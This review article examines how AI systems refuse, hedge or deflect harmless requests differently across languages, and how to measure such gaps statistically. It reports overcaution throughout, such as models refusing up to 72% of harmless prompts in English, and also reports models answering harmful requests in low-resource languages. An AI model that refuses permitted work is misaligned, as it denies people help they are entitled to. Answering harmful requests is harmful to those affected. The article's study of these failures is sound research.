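# Unequal refusals and hedging by AI systems across language communities

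## What are safety interventions, and why might they work differently by language?

A safety intervention is anything a developer adds to an AI system to make it decline or soften harmful output. It may be part of the model's training, a separate filter or a set of standing instructions. All of these cause mistakes, and a common one is refusing a harmless request. Developers build and test safety interventions mostly in English, but people use chatbots in many languages, so the mistakes may affect some language communities more than others. If so, the system works worse for one social group than for another, which researchers call a quality-of-service harm. Perhaps unexpectedly, several studies from 2026 find more outright refusals of harmless requests in English than in languages with little digital text, and more replies in those languages that miss the question altogether.

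### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of a family of open models, so outsiders can follow the whole process. They pretrained these models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. After pretraining, a model can continue a text plausibly, but it does not consistently answer questions or decline to answer them.

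Tuning supplies those habits. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers to requests. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to the same request, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Olmo 3 then goes through reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. The tuning data are far smaller than the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, a safety dataset in that mix, contributes 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

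Safety tuning is the part of this process that teaches the model which requests to refuse and how. A safety preference pair typically labels a refusal as the better answer and the model's own compliant reply as the worse one. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two sources of refusals. Refusals written by people were so unlike the model's usual wording that training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other things it had learned. Training on refusals that the model itself had been instructed to write taught it to decline unsafe requests without either side effect. Even the phrasing of training examples can therefore affect how often a model refuses.

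*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures how often the smaller Olmo 3 models give unsafe answers after each training stage, using SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. In the version built for direct replies, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate examples, cut the rate to 3.0%. DPO then raised it, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement came from the supervised fine-tuning stage, but the stages differ in both data and method, so it is unclear from these figures which of the two was responsible.

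If safety training depends mostly on examples, the language of those examples ought to matter. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily English-centred and gives three reasons they stay that way. Native speakers willing to write harmful prompts are slow and costly to recruit. Machine translation misses the local context that makes a request dangerous in one country and innocent in another. Language models asked to write or translate the examples often refuse, because the material is harmful by design. A model tuned on English examples then has to apply what it learned to Lao or Hausa through whatever connections between languages it formed in pretraining.

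### Where a refusal comes from

Many services run a separate filter, a second program that classifies text as acceptable or not, so a refusal may come from the filter rather than from the model's training. Microsoft's filter for its Azure OpenAI service checks both the user's prompt and the model's completion. If it blocks either, the user may get no answer even where the model would have given a good one. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. For other languages, Microsoft warns in its documentation that "the quality might vary" and tells customers to do their own testing.

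The operator, meaning the company or public body that builds a service on someone else's model, can also cause refusals through standing instructions that apply to every conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a document on how its models should behave, requires models to follow developers' and users' instructions except in categories where they must refuse or give a "safe completion", roughly an answer that helps as far as it safely can. OpenAI ranks its own rules, the developer's instructions and the user's in what it calls a chain of command. A pharmacy could thus tell its chatbot never to discuss doses, and the chatbot would decline a question that the same model answers elsewhere.

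Users usually cannot tell which of these produced the refusal they see, but the source matters a great deal when comparing languages. A filter tested in eight languages may make errors in a ninth even when the model behind it responds well, and an operator's English instructions may have to govern a conversation in Amharic.

### Refusing, hedging and missing the question

A user might ask an AI system a harmless medical question, such as whether an adult can take ibuprofen and paracetamol on the same day. A direct answer would be that most adults can, if they keep to the dose on each packet. A system can fall short of that answer in several ways.

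| Kind of reply | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | States that it will not answer | "I can't help with questions about medicines." |
| Partial refusal | Declines and answers in the same reply | "I can't advise on doses, but many adults do take both." |
| Hedging | Answers with disclaimers, vagueness or referrals that reduce the use of the answer | "It may suit some people, but everyone is different. Please see a doctor first." |
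| Deflection | Neither refuses nor answers, usually because the model did not understand | "Ibuprofen comes as tablets, capsules and gels." |

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request. The first reply in the table is an over-refusal because the question was harmless, but the same reply would be correct if someone had asked how to poison a relative. The partial refusal is a milder case of the same error.

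The distinction between refusal and partial refusal follows *XSTest* (2023), a set of prompts that test for what it calls exaggerated safety. Its graders counted a reply that left the original question unanswered as a full refusal, even if it offered alternatives. They counted any direct attempt at an answer as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant. Under that rule, the hedged reply above would count as full compliance, and the deflection might too.

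In several African languages, models often do not reliably understand the question, so *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels deflection separately. This distinction matters little in languages that a model reliably understands. The benchmark includes 100 harmless prompts translated into each of seven African languages, partly to expose failures of comprehension. Akinode, Li and colleagues point out that even an explicit refusal of a harmless prompt can mean that the model failed to understand it and so made no judgement about safety. The labels are also less reliable in such languages because automatic graders make more errors there.

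### What makes a language less-resourced

A less-resourced language has little digital text, labelled data or tooling for training and testing models. Researchers mostly call these languages "low-resource", a term they use loosely. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examines 150 papers and finds four overlapping reasons for the label: political and economic disadvantage, a shortage of people and devices, a shortage of data and tools, and speakers' lack of say in what gets built. A lack of labelled data was the most common criterion.

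Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted some 2,500 languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*. They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text. Their classification is the most common starting point for later work.

| Class | Examples | Speakers | Share of languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (least data) | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 1.0 billion | 88.17% |
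| 1 | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri | 1.0 billion | 8.93% |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Maltese, Irish | 300 million | 0.76% |
| 3 | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.1 billion | 1.13% |
| 4 | Russian, Dutch, Korean | 1.6 billion | 0.72% |
| 5 (most data) | English, Spanish, Japanese | 2.5 billion | 0.28% |

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, revised the scheme for the era of large language models, using the number of words in a cleaned collection of web text. The upper limits, which they call indicative, are 5 million words for the lowest tier, 2 billion for the second and 100 billion for the third, and high-resource languages are above that.

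A language's resource level doesn't always match its number of speakers. Joshi and colleagues compare Dutch, which had about 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, with Somali, which had about 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. Stanford's *How AI is leaving non-English speakers behind* notes that Swahili has about 200 million speakers but too little digitised text, while Welsh has far fewer speakers and is well documented. Larger languages are also unevenly represented. According to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026), English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive, and 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Arabic accounts for 0.7% of the pages and 4.1% of the speakers.

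A language's legal status is also separate from its class. Greenlandic, or Kalaallisut, is Greenland's official language and the language of its schools, but it is in class 1. Irish and Maltese are national languages of European states but are only in class 2. Official status is also a poor guide to who can use a language. English is official in Malawi, but Zamir and colleagues note that fewer than 4% of people there speak it.

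A language's script is also not a reliable guide to its resource level. Japanese is in the top resource class without using the Latin alphabet, while Igbo, Chichewa and Yorùbá, all written in Latin letters, are the least-resourced group in TukaBench. Script may still have an effect of its own. Akinode and colleagues place Amharic and Hausa at a comparable resource level, but models deflected considerably more often in Amharic. They suspect the cause is Amharic's Ge'ez script, which the software that splits text into tokens handles inefficiently. This remains a hypothesis because Amharic is the only language in their set with a non-Latin script.

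The amount of data in a language, its number of speakers and its legal standing tend to be related. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) finds that datasets and technology are concentrated in institutional languages (those with a place in public life) that have many speakers. English and Igbo differ in all three properties, so if a study finds a difference in refusals between them, any of the three could be the cause.

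### A research field that works in English

Like the data, safety research is skewed toward English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the main conferences and workshops on language technology. Among those about safety, the number of English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number of all other papers rose from 1 to 35. Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Smaller languages mostly appeared in papers that covered many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

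The lead widened partly because the whole field grew. On the same counts, the share of papers covering languages beyond English rose from one in seven to nearly one in four. Half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied, whereas every other paper did. Leaving it unnamed makes it easy to mistake a result about English for a result about the model. Developers show a similar pattern. Of 24 top-ranking models with a published report, 20 offered broad multilingual support, but only 5 had reports describing safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

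### Two errors, sometimes in the same language

Research on safety across languages began with the opposite error, under-refusal, in which models answered harmful requests in less-resourced languages that they refused in English.

In a simplified model, a system gives each request a harm score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The under-refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that score below the threshold, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests above it. Raising the threshold reduces over-refusal but increases under-refusal, and lowering it does the reverse. *PowerBench* (2026) notes this pattern in earlier tests, where models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more safe ones. But if a system understands a language poorly, the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap more, and both error rates can rise together.

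AI systems can answer too many harmful requests and refuse too many harmless ones in the same language. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and only 43.9% in low-resource languages, where they still refused 9.8% of harmless requests. Poor comprehension probably doesn't fully explain these failures, because the models' internal activity still separated harmful from harmless requests fairly well in most of the 23 languages. The harm scores also shifted between resource levels, so a threshold that suits English could be wrong for other languages.

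Models differ widely in how often they comply with harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both errors across 60 languages. To measure over-refusal, they used benign minimal pairs, which are harmful requests made harmless by changing only the harmful words. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with 0.4% of translated harmful requests but refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct refused only 4.6% of the harmless requests, and it complied with none of the harmful ones in English but 13.7% in translation. Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, made each error about 10% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B had low rates of both errors, complying with 0.4% of harmful requests and refusing 3.5% of harmless ones, though its over-refusal rose to 17.0% on a second set of prompts. These over-refusal figures are probably too high.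 Safety experts fluent in the languages checked a sample and agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, often because the reworded prompt still seemed harmful.

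## How should a difference in refusals be measured?

A comparison between languages starts with four counts for each language: harmless requests answered, harmless requests refused, harmful requests answered, and harmful requests refused. The table gives invented figures for one language, with 1,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones.

| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 900 | 100 |
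| Harmful requests | 20 | 80 |

The over-refusal rate uses only the top row. The system refused 100 of 1,000 harmless requests, so the rate is 10%. The under-refusal rate uses only the bottom row and is 20%. Suppose that in a comparison language the system refuses 20 of the same 1,000 harmless requests, or 2%. The refusal gap is then 8 percentage points, and the higher over-refusal rate is five times the lower one.

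The overall refusal rate, which combines the two rows and is 16% in the table, is much less useful. It would rise if people sent more harmful requests, even if the system made no more mistakes. A service's logs usually provide only this figure, because nobody has sorted the requests into harmless and harmful. Researchers therefore mostly rely on test sets that are already labeled.

### Which rates should be equal

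Demographic parity, one of several measures computer scientists use to compare such tables between groups, requires the same overall rate of a decision, such as refusal, for every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* for two reasons. A system can satisfy it while judging one group carefully and another carelessly, as long as the overall rates match. It also rules out a perfectly accurate system whenever the correct rates differ between groups. For example, a chatbot that refused every harmful request and no harmless ones would violate demographic parity if harmful requests were more common in French than in Wolof.

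Their alternative, equalised odds, requires equal rates within each row of the table. For refusals, this means the same over-refusal rate and the same under-refusal rate in every language. They also define a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which covers only people who qualify for the favourable outcome. In lending, for example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. For refusals, the favourable outcome is an answer and the people who qualify are those with harmless requests, so equal opportunity means a refusal gap of zero.

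A system could achieve a gap of zero by refusing harmless requests equally often in every language, so the gap should be reported alongside worst-group performance, which here means the over-refusal rate in the language where it is highest. That rate improves only when the worst-served speakers get better service, and it exposes a single badly served language that an average over 60 languages would hide. With few prompts per language, however, the highest of 60 measured rates is high partly by chance, so it tends to overstate the problem.

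### When harmful requests are commoner in one language

A developer might prefer to judge fairness by whether the system's refusals are correct equally often in each language. In the table, 80 of the 180 refusals were correct, or 44%. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value (PPV), and they use the term predictive parity when the PPV is equal between groups.

Predictive parity and equal error rates can conflict, as they did in a dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that when groups reoffend at different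 rates, a tool with predictive parity must have unequal error rates. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The proof rests on one equation. In terms of refusals, with p as the share of all requests that are harmful, it is:

over-refusal rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − under-refusal rate)

Suppose that harmful requests make up 5% of the traffic in one language and 20% in another. In both, the system misses 10% of harmful requests, and 80% of its refusals are correct. It then refuses 1.2% of harmless requests in the first language and 5.6% in the second. A harmless request is nearly five times as likely to be refused in the second language, even though the same share of refusals is correct in both. If the developer instead held the refusal rate for harmless requests at 2% in both, 70% of refusals would be correct in the first language and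 92% in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result about scores, which would apply to a filter that gives each request a probability of being harmful. Their first condition is calibration within each language: about 30% of the requests that score 30% should be harmful. The second is that harmless requests should have the same average score in both languages, and the third is that harmful requests should too. No scoring method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or harmful requests are equally common in both languages. A method can meet them approximately only if one of those exceptions approximately holds.

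These results do not justify a refusal gap on a matched test set. When researchers translate the same prompts into every language, the proportion of harmful prompts is the same in each, so the conflict between equalising different rates disappears. In live traffic that proportion can differ between languages, and the developer then has to choose which rates to equalise. For someone with a harmless question, the over-refusal rate is more relevant, because it is the chance that the system will wrongly refuse to answer.

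### Ratios of answers and ratios of refusals

In the example at the start, the system answered 98% of harmless requests in one language and 90% in the other. The ratio of these answer rates is 0.92, which suggests a small difference. But the same replies give refusal rates of 2% and 10%, and the second is five times the first.

The choice matters because a well-known American rule of thumb for hiring uses the ratio of favourable outcomes. Under this four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If an answer counts as selection, a ratio of 0.92 passes easily. If the system refused 2% of harmless requests in the best-served language, another language would fail the test only if its refusal rate exceeded 21.6%, almost eleven times as high. The rule can therefore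 miss large relative differences in refusals when refusals are rare.

The four-fifths rule was never precise. *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, a law-journal article, calls it arbitrary and points out that the guidelines' section on impact does not discuss statistical significance or power.

The ratio of refusals can mislead in the other direction. Rates of 0.1% and 0.5% also differ fivefold, but the gap affects only 4 in every 1,000 harmless requests. The ratio is also unstable when refusals are few. If a system refuses 2 of 100 prompts in one language and 10 of 100 in another, one more refusal in the first language cuts the ratio from 5 to 3.3. It is safest to report both rates, so that readers can calculate the difference or the ratio themselves.

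### Replies that neither refuse nor answer

The two-by-two table classifies every reply as an answer or a refusal. This classification fails when a model barely understands the language. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, gave 50 harmless Somali prompts to four small open models and labelled the replies by hand.

| Model | On topic | Helpful | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 22% | 2% | 34% |
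| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 0% | 12% |

Llama scored best of the four models on over-refusal, with no refusals, but only one of its 50 replies was helpful. The models date from 2024, so these results don't show how current systems handle Somali. They do show that a refusal rate alone can be a poor measure of the service people get.

Poor comprehension can make the better-served language group appear worse off when only refusals are compared. Suppose a system refuses 10% of the harmless requests it understands, and it understands all of them in English but only 60% in another language. It would refuse 10% of harmless requests in English and 6% in the other language, so English speakers would appear worse off. But if it deflects the requests it doesn't understand, total failure is 10% in English and 46% in the other language. Studies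 should therefore label deflections separately and report total failure on harmless requests beside the refusals. Akinode and colleagues found that, on harmless prompts, English and African languages differed more clearly in deflection than in refusal.

One can also calculate the refusal rate among intelligible replies only, as Dahir did for harmful prompts. In the example above, this would give 10% in both languages and correctly suggest that the system was equally cautious in each. But the requests a model understands in a less-resourced language may be the simpler ones, and then the two sets of requests no longer match.

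Studies also define the labels differently. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a "soft deflection", such as a reply that opens with a caution and never gives any substance, as a refusal, because the user has no answer to act on. It puts requests for clarification in a separate, ambiguous class. Dahir labels both off-topic replies and clarifying questions "unclear". Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, count a reply that complies but adds a disclaimer as a partial refusal, while other researchers would call it hedging or a plain answer. Rates from two studies are therefore not comparable unless their definitions match. Even within one study, the definition affects the measured gap between languages if a type of borderline reply is more common in one of them.

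### Whether the requests match and are harmless

Researchers measure a refusal gap by making the same requests in two languages, but translation can change what a request means. In the set that Akinode and colleagues translated, one harmful prompt asks for a guide to cheating in online exams, and its harmless counterpart asks for a guide on "how to get an edge in online exams". In a language without this idiom, a translator has to choose between a phrase that means doing better and one that suggests unfair advantage. If the system refuses only the second phrasing, the gap reflects the translator's choice of words.

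Machine translation often introduces errors into prompts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) checked a sample of 500 safety prompts translated by a language model and found errors in 71% of the Bengali versions and 36% of the Malay ones. After models assessed and revised the translations, human inspectors still found errors in 12% of the Bengali versions and 3% of the Malay ones. Many of these errors may not affect whether a prompt seems harmful. But the remaining error rate was four times as high in Bengali, so comparing refusals in the two languages would partly mean comparing translation quality.

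Human editing reduces the problem but takes more work. Akinode and colleagues had native speakers correct every machine translation. For Yorùbá they also had to find a different translation system, because Google Translate did not reliably keep the accents and dots that distinguish words, and commercial language models often refused to translate sensitive prompts. For the harmless prompts, the body of the paper describes faithful translations that keep Western names and settings, but the instructions to annotators call for replacing them with local ones. If annotators followed the instructions, some African-language prompts differ from the English ones in content as well as language.

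People can also disagree about whether a prompt is harmless, as the expert check on Neuwinger and colleagues' prompts showed. Ning and colleagues graded prompts on four levels of severity and report agreement between annotators of 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Mislabelled prompts can create an apparent difference in over-refusal between languages where none exists. Suppose a system refuses 5% of harmless requests in both English and another language, but a fifth of the prompts labelled harmless in a test set are actually harmful. Suppose also that the system refuses 88% of harmful requests in English and 44% in the other language, close to the rates that *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found for high-resource and low-resource languages. The measured over-refusal rates would be 21.6% in English and 12.8% in the other language,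 although the true rate is 5% in both. A finding of more over-refusal in English is therefore stronger if native speakers have confirmed that the prompts are harmless.

### How studies detect a refusal

Few studies have the resources to have people read every reply. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes the common substitutes: searching for typical phrases, using a classifier trained to recognise refusals, or asking a general language model to judge.

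Phrase searches are easy to run and repeat, but they can undercount or overcount refusals, depending on the list and on how the models phrase their replies. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", on 200 replies that people had labelled. Of the replies the search flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified 94% of the replies correctly. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a phrase search found more refusals than human readers did, and agreed with them on 80% of replies.

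*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, on replies to the XSTest prompts, a phrase search agreed with the human consensus 90.0% of the time and a trained classifier 96.3%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies, which limits how accurate any detector can be.

Phrase lists can miss refusals in languages they weren't written for. The list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025), for example, contains only English expressions. Applied to replies in Hausa, it would find a refusal only when the model switched to English, so a study that used it could report a low over-refusal rate in Hausa simply because it missed the Hausa refusals. Translating the list would help, but speakers of the language would still have to check how models actually decline requests in it.

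### How well automatic graders read each language

Language models can grade replies in many languages, but not equally well. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label 1,500 replies, 250 in each of six languages, as harmful compliance, refusal or deflection. They then compared the majority label with the labels from three automatic graders.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
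|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yorùbá | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

With GPT-4.1, which graded the main experiments, agreement with native speakers was 23 points higher in Swahili than in Amharic. With the newer graders, the difference was 12 or 13 points, partly because they agreed less with the Swahili speakers. All these replies were to harmful prompts, so agreement on replies to harmless ones could be higher or lower. The figures probably overstate agreement a little, because Akinode and colleagues left out replies on which all three native speakers disagreed.

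Other research suggests that the problem is general. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of five graders in 25 languages, in which agreement averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in low-resource languages, even for graders trained on many languages. Yet studies often don't check their graders. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found 650 papers on language technology that mentioned automatic graders, but only 33 that used them as evaluators in multilingual or low-resource settings. Most of these relied on a single grader. According to the review, graders often overestimate performance in low-resource languages.

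A model used as a grader can also refuse to classify a reply. When Dahir used a Claude model to classify 800 replies, it declined 34 for safety reasons, and Dahir labelled those by hand. If a researcher dropped such replies instead, and the grader declined more often in one language, the measured gap between languages would shift.

### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Unequal graders can create a refusal gap where none exists. Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other replies that it correctly labels as something else. The rate that a study measures is then:

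measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a system refuses 10% of harmless requests in each of two languages, and the grader is better in one of them.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True over-refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Refusals correctly labelled | 9.0% | 7.0% |
| Other replies wrongly labelled refusals | 4.5% | 13.5% |
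| Measured over-refusal rate | 13.5% | 20.5% |

The study would report a gap of 7 points, entirely because of the grader. In language B the grader misses more real refusals, but its false alarms outnumber the misses because nine in ten replies are not refusals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that imperfect graders in general overstate low rates and understate high ones. Both graders here overstate true rates below one in three and understate those above it. Over-refusal is usually rarer than that, so poor grading will often exaggerate its rate.

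Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is 0.085/0.85 for language A and 0.055/0.55 for language B, which is 10% in both cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) advises applying the correction separately within each group when accuracy may differ between groups. Here, that requires native speakers to label a sample of replies in every language. If a researcher corrected language B's rate using the grader's accuracy in language A, the result would be 18.2%, and the false gap between the languages would grow from 7 points to 8.

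*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies this shortcut in comparisons between models, where the algebra is the same. The error grows as the denominator of the formula shrinks, so a shared correction causes the largest errors where the grader is weakest. In a case study with biology questions, the shared correction produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

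Even a proper correction makes the estimate less precise. The sampling error also has to be divided by the denominator, which multiplies it by 1.8 in language B, and the estimates of sensitivity and specificity add further uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues give an example from a study in East Africa, where 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. But the standard error was 3.7 points, larger than the estimate itself, mainly because the specificity figure came from only 32 people. Over-refusal is also usually rare, so the hand-labelled sample needs plenty of replies that are not refusals. Lee and colleagues calculate that when the measured rate is 30% and the test set is unlimited, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 needs about 200 labelled replies to get a 95% interval narrower than 10 points. A study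 of ten languages would then need about 2,000 labels.

If a grader does no better than chance, the formula's denominator is zero and no correction is possible. The formula can also give a rate below 0% or above 100%, a sign that the accuracy figures do not fit the replies in the study.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Any test set is a sample of the requests that people might send, so its results vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a rate p from n independent prompts as √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. With 100 prompts, that is about 10 points either way at a refusal rate of 50% and about 6 points at a rate of 10%. Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many prompts.

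The difference between two languages' refusal rates is more uncertain than either rate. If the prompts in each language were unrelated, the difference between two rates near 50%, each measured on 100 prompts, would have a margin of error of 14 percentage points. But researchers usually ask the same questions in both languages, and a system is more likely to refuse a prompt in another language if it refuses it in English. Miller recommends a paired analysis, which takes the difference on each prompt and so removes the variation that the languages share. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the margin falls from 14 points to 10, the same reduction as doubling the number of prompts would give.

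Pooling translations across languages creates the opposite risk. A set of 250 questions in ten languages has 2,500 items, but they are not independent because each question appears ten times. In Miller's analysis of a multilingual mathematics test of this design, the correct standard error was almost twice the one calculated as if every item were independent. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work reporting that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

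Testing many languages adds another source of false findings. If a researcher compares 59 languages with English at the usual 5% significance level, about three will appear to differ by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends combining pairing with a correction for multiple comparisons. The advice is for comparing several models on the same questions, but it applies equally to comparing several languages.

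Dahir's main experiment is a small example of a paired analysis. It used the same 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali, so it measured correct refusals and cannot show over-refusal, but the same method would work for both. Gemma-2-9B refused 100% of the prompts in English and 60% in Somali, a gap of 40 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 50. Dahir calculated the interval using the bootstrap. A computer drew 100 prompt pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. It repeated this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

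The bootstrap fails when the refusal rate is exactly 100%, because every random draw also gives 100% and the interval has no width. For those cases Dahir used the Wilson interval, which remains valid at the extremes and gave a range of 96% to 100%. Dahir also applied McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts that a model refused in one language and not the other. If language made no difference, these should split about evenly between the two languages. Gemma refused 40 prompts in only one language, and that language was always English.

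The human check in this study was much weaker than the statistics. Dahir, a native speaker, compared 74 of the automatic labels with their own and agreed with every one. But Dahir could see the grader's label and reasoning, and had also verified the Somali translations. Only 6 of the 74 replies were compliant, and most of the others were formulaic refusals or obvious nonsense, which are easy to label. Dahir therefore describes the exercise as a consistency check and plans to add a second native speaker who cannot see the labels. The 50 harmless Somali prompts had no English counterparts, so they can't be used to measure a difference in refusals between the two languages. Because there were so few of them, Aya's over-refusal rate of 34% is also uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

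## Do speakers of less-resourced languages meet more refusals?

Speakers of less-resourced languages mostly do not meet more refusals. Three studies from 2026 tested AI models with harmless requests in English and in less-resourced languages, and most of the models that refused any requests refused more often in English. The exceptions tend to be small or in languages with a fair amount of data, such as Dutch and Arabic. But fewer refusals did not usually mean more answers. In African languages, most models answered fewer harmless requests than in English because their responses more often failed to address the question.

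### English and six African languages

Akinode and colleagues took their 100 harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, an English test set of harmful prompts and harmless ones on similar themes. They gave eight models the originals and their translations, and GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as an answer, a refusal or a deflection. The African figures below are averages over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yorùbá. These averages differ slightly from the published ones, which include English.

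| Model | Refused in English | Refused in African languages | Deflected in English | Deflected in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 58.7% | 12% | 17.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52% | 43.5% | 7% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 48% | 39.3% | 11% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 41.7% | 16% | 28.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46% | 37.8% | 13% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 41.3% | 13% | 27.2% |
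| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 23.5% | 12% | 38.8% |
| Grok 3 | 32% | 31.3% | 17% | 31.5% |

On average, every model refused less often in the African languages. The drop was under 1 percentage point for Grok 3 and 17.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. With 100 prompts, chance can produce a difference of about 10 points between two languages, so only the drops for Haiku and GPT-5.2 stand out. All eight models changed in the same direction, which is some further evidence of a real difference, but weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would give, because the models all answered the same prompts.

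Akinode and colleagues conclude that refusals do not clearly separate English from the African languages. In nine of the 48 combinations of a model and an African language, the model refused more often than it did in English. Eight of those nine differences were 4 percentage points or less. The other was Grok 3 in Hausa, where it refused 42% of prompts, compared with 32% in English. Deflection separates the languages much more clearly, as it was more common than in English in 46 of the 48 combinations.

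Refusal rates near 50% are very high for harmless prompts. Akinode and colleagues suggest that the models react to alarming words and give too little weight to the request as a whole. Some of the prompts may also be borderline, so that refusing them would be defensible. Like mislabelled prompts, these could inflate the over-refusal rate more in English than in the African languages. The grading is also uncertain, because native speakers checked only replies to harmful prompts in the African languages.

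### Sixty languages

Neuwinger and colleagues covered far more languages by generating their prompts automatically. They started with 200 harmful English requests from HarmBench, an existing test set. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled blanks. For example, the template for a request to write a message encouraging students to join in bullying a classmate had blanks for the group, the activity and the victim. Gemma then translated each template and filled the blanks directly in the target language. With harmless words in the blanks, the same template might become a request for a message encouraging students to join in a classmate's birthday party.

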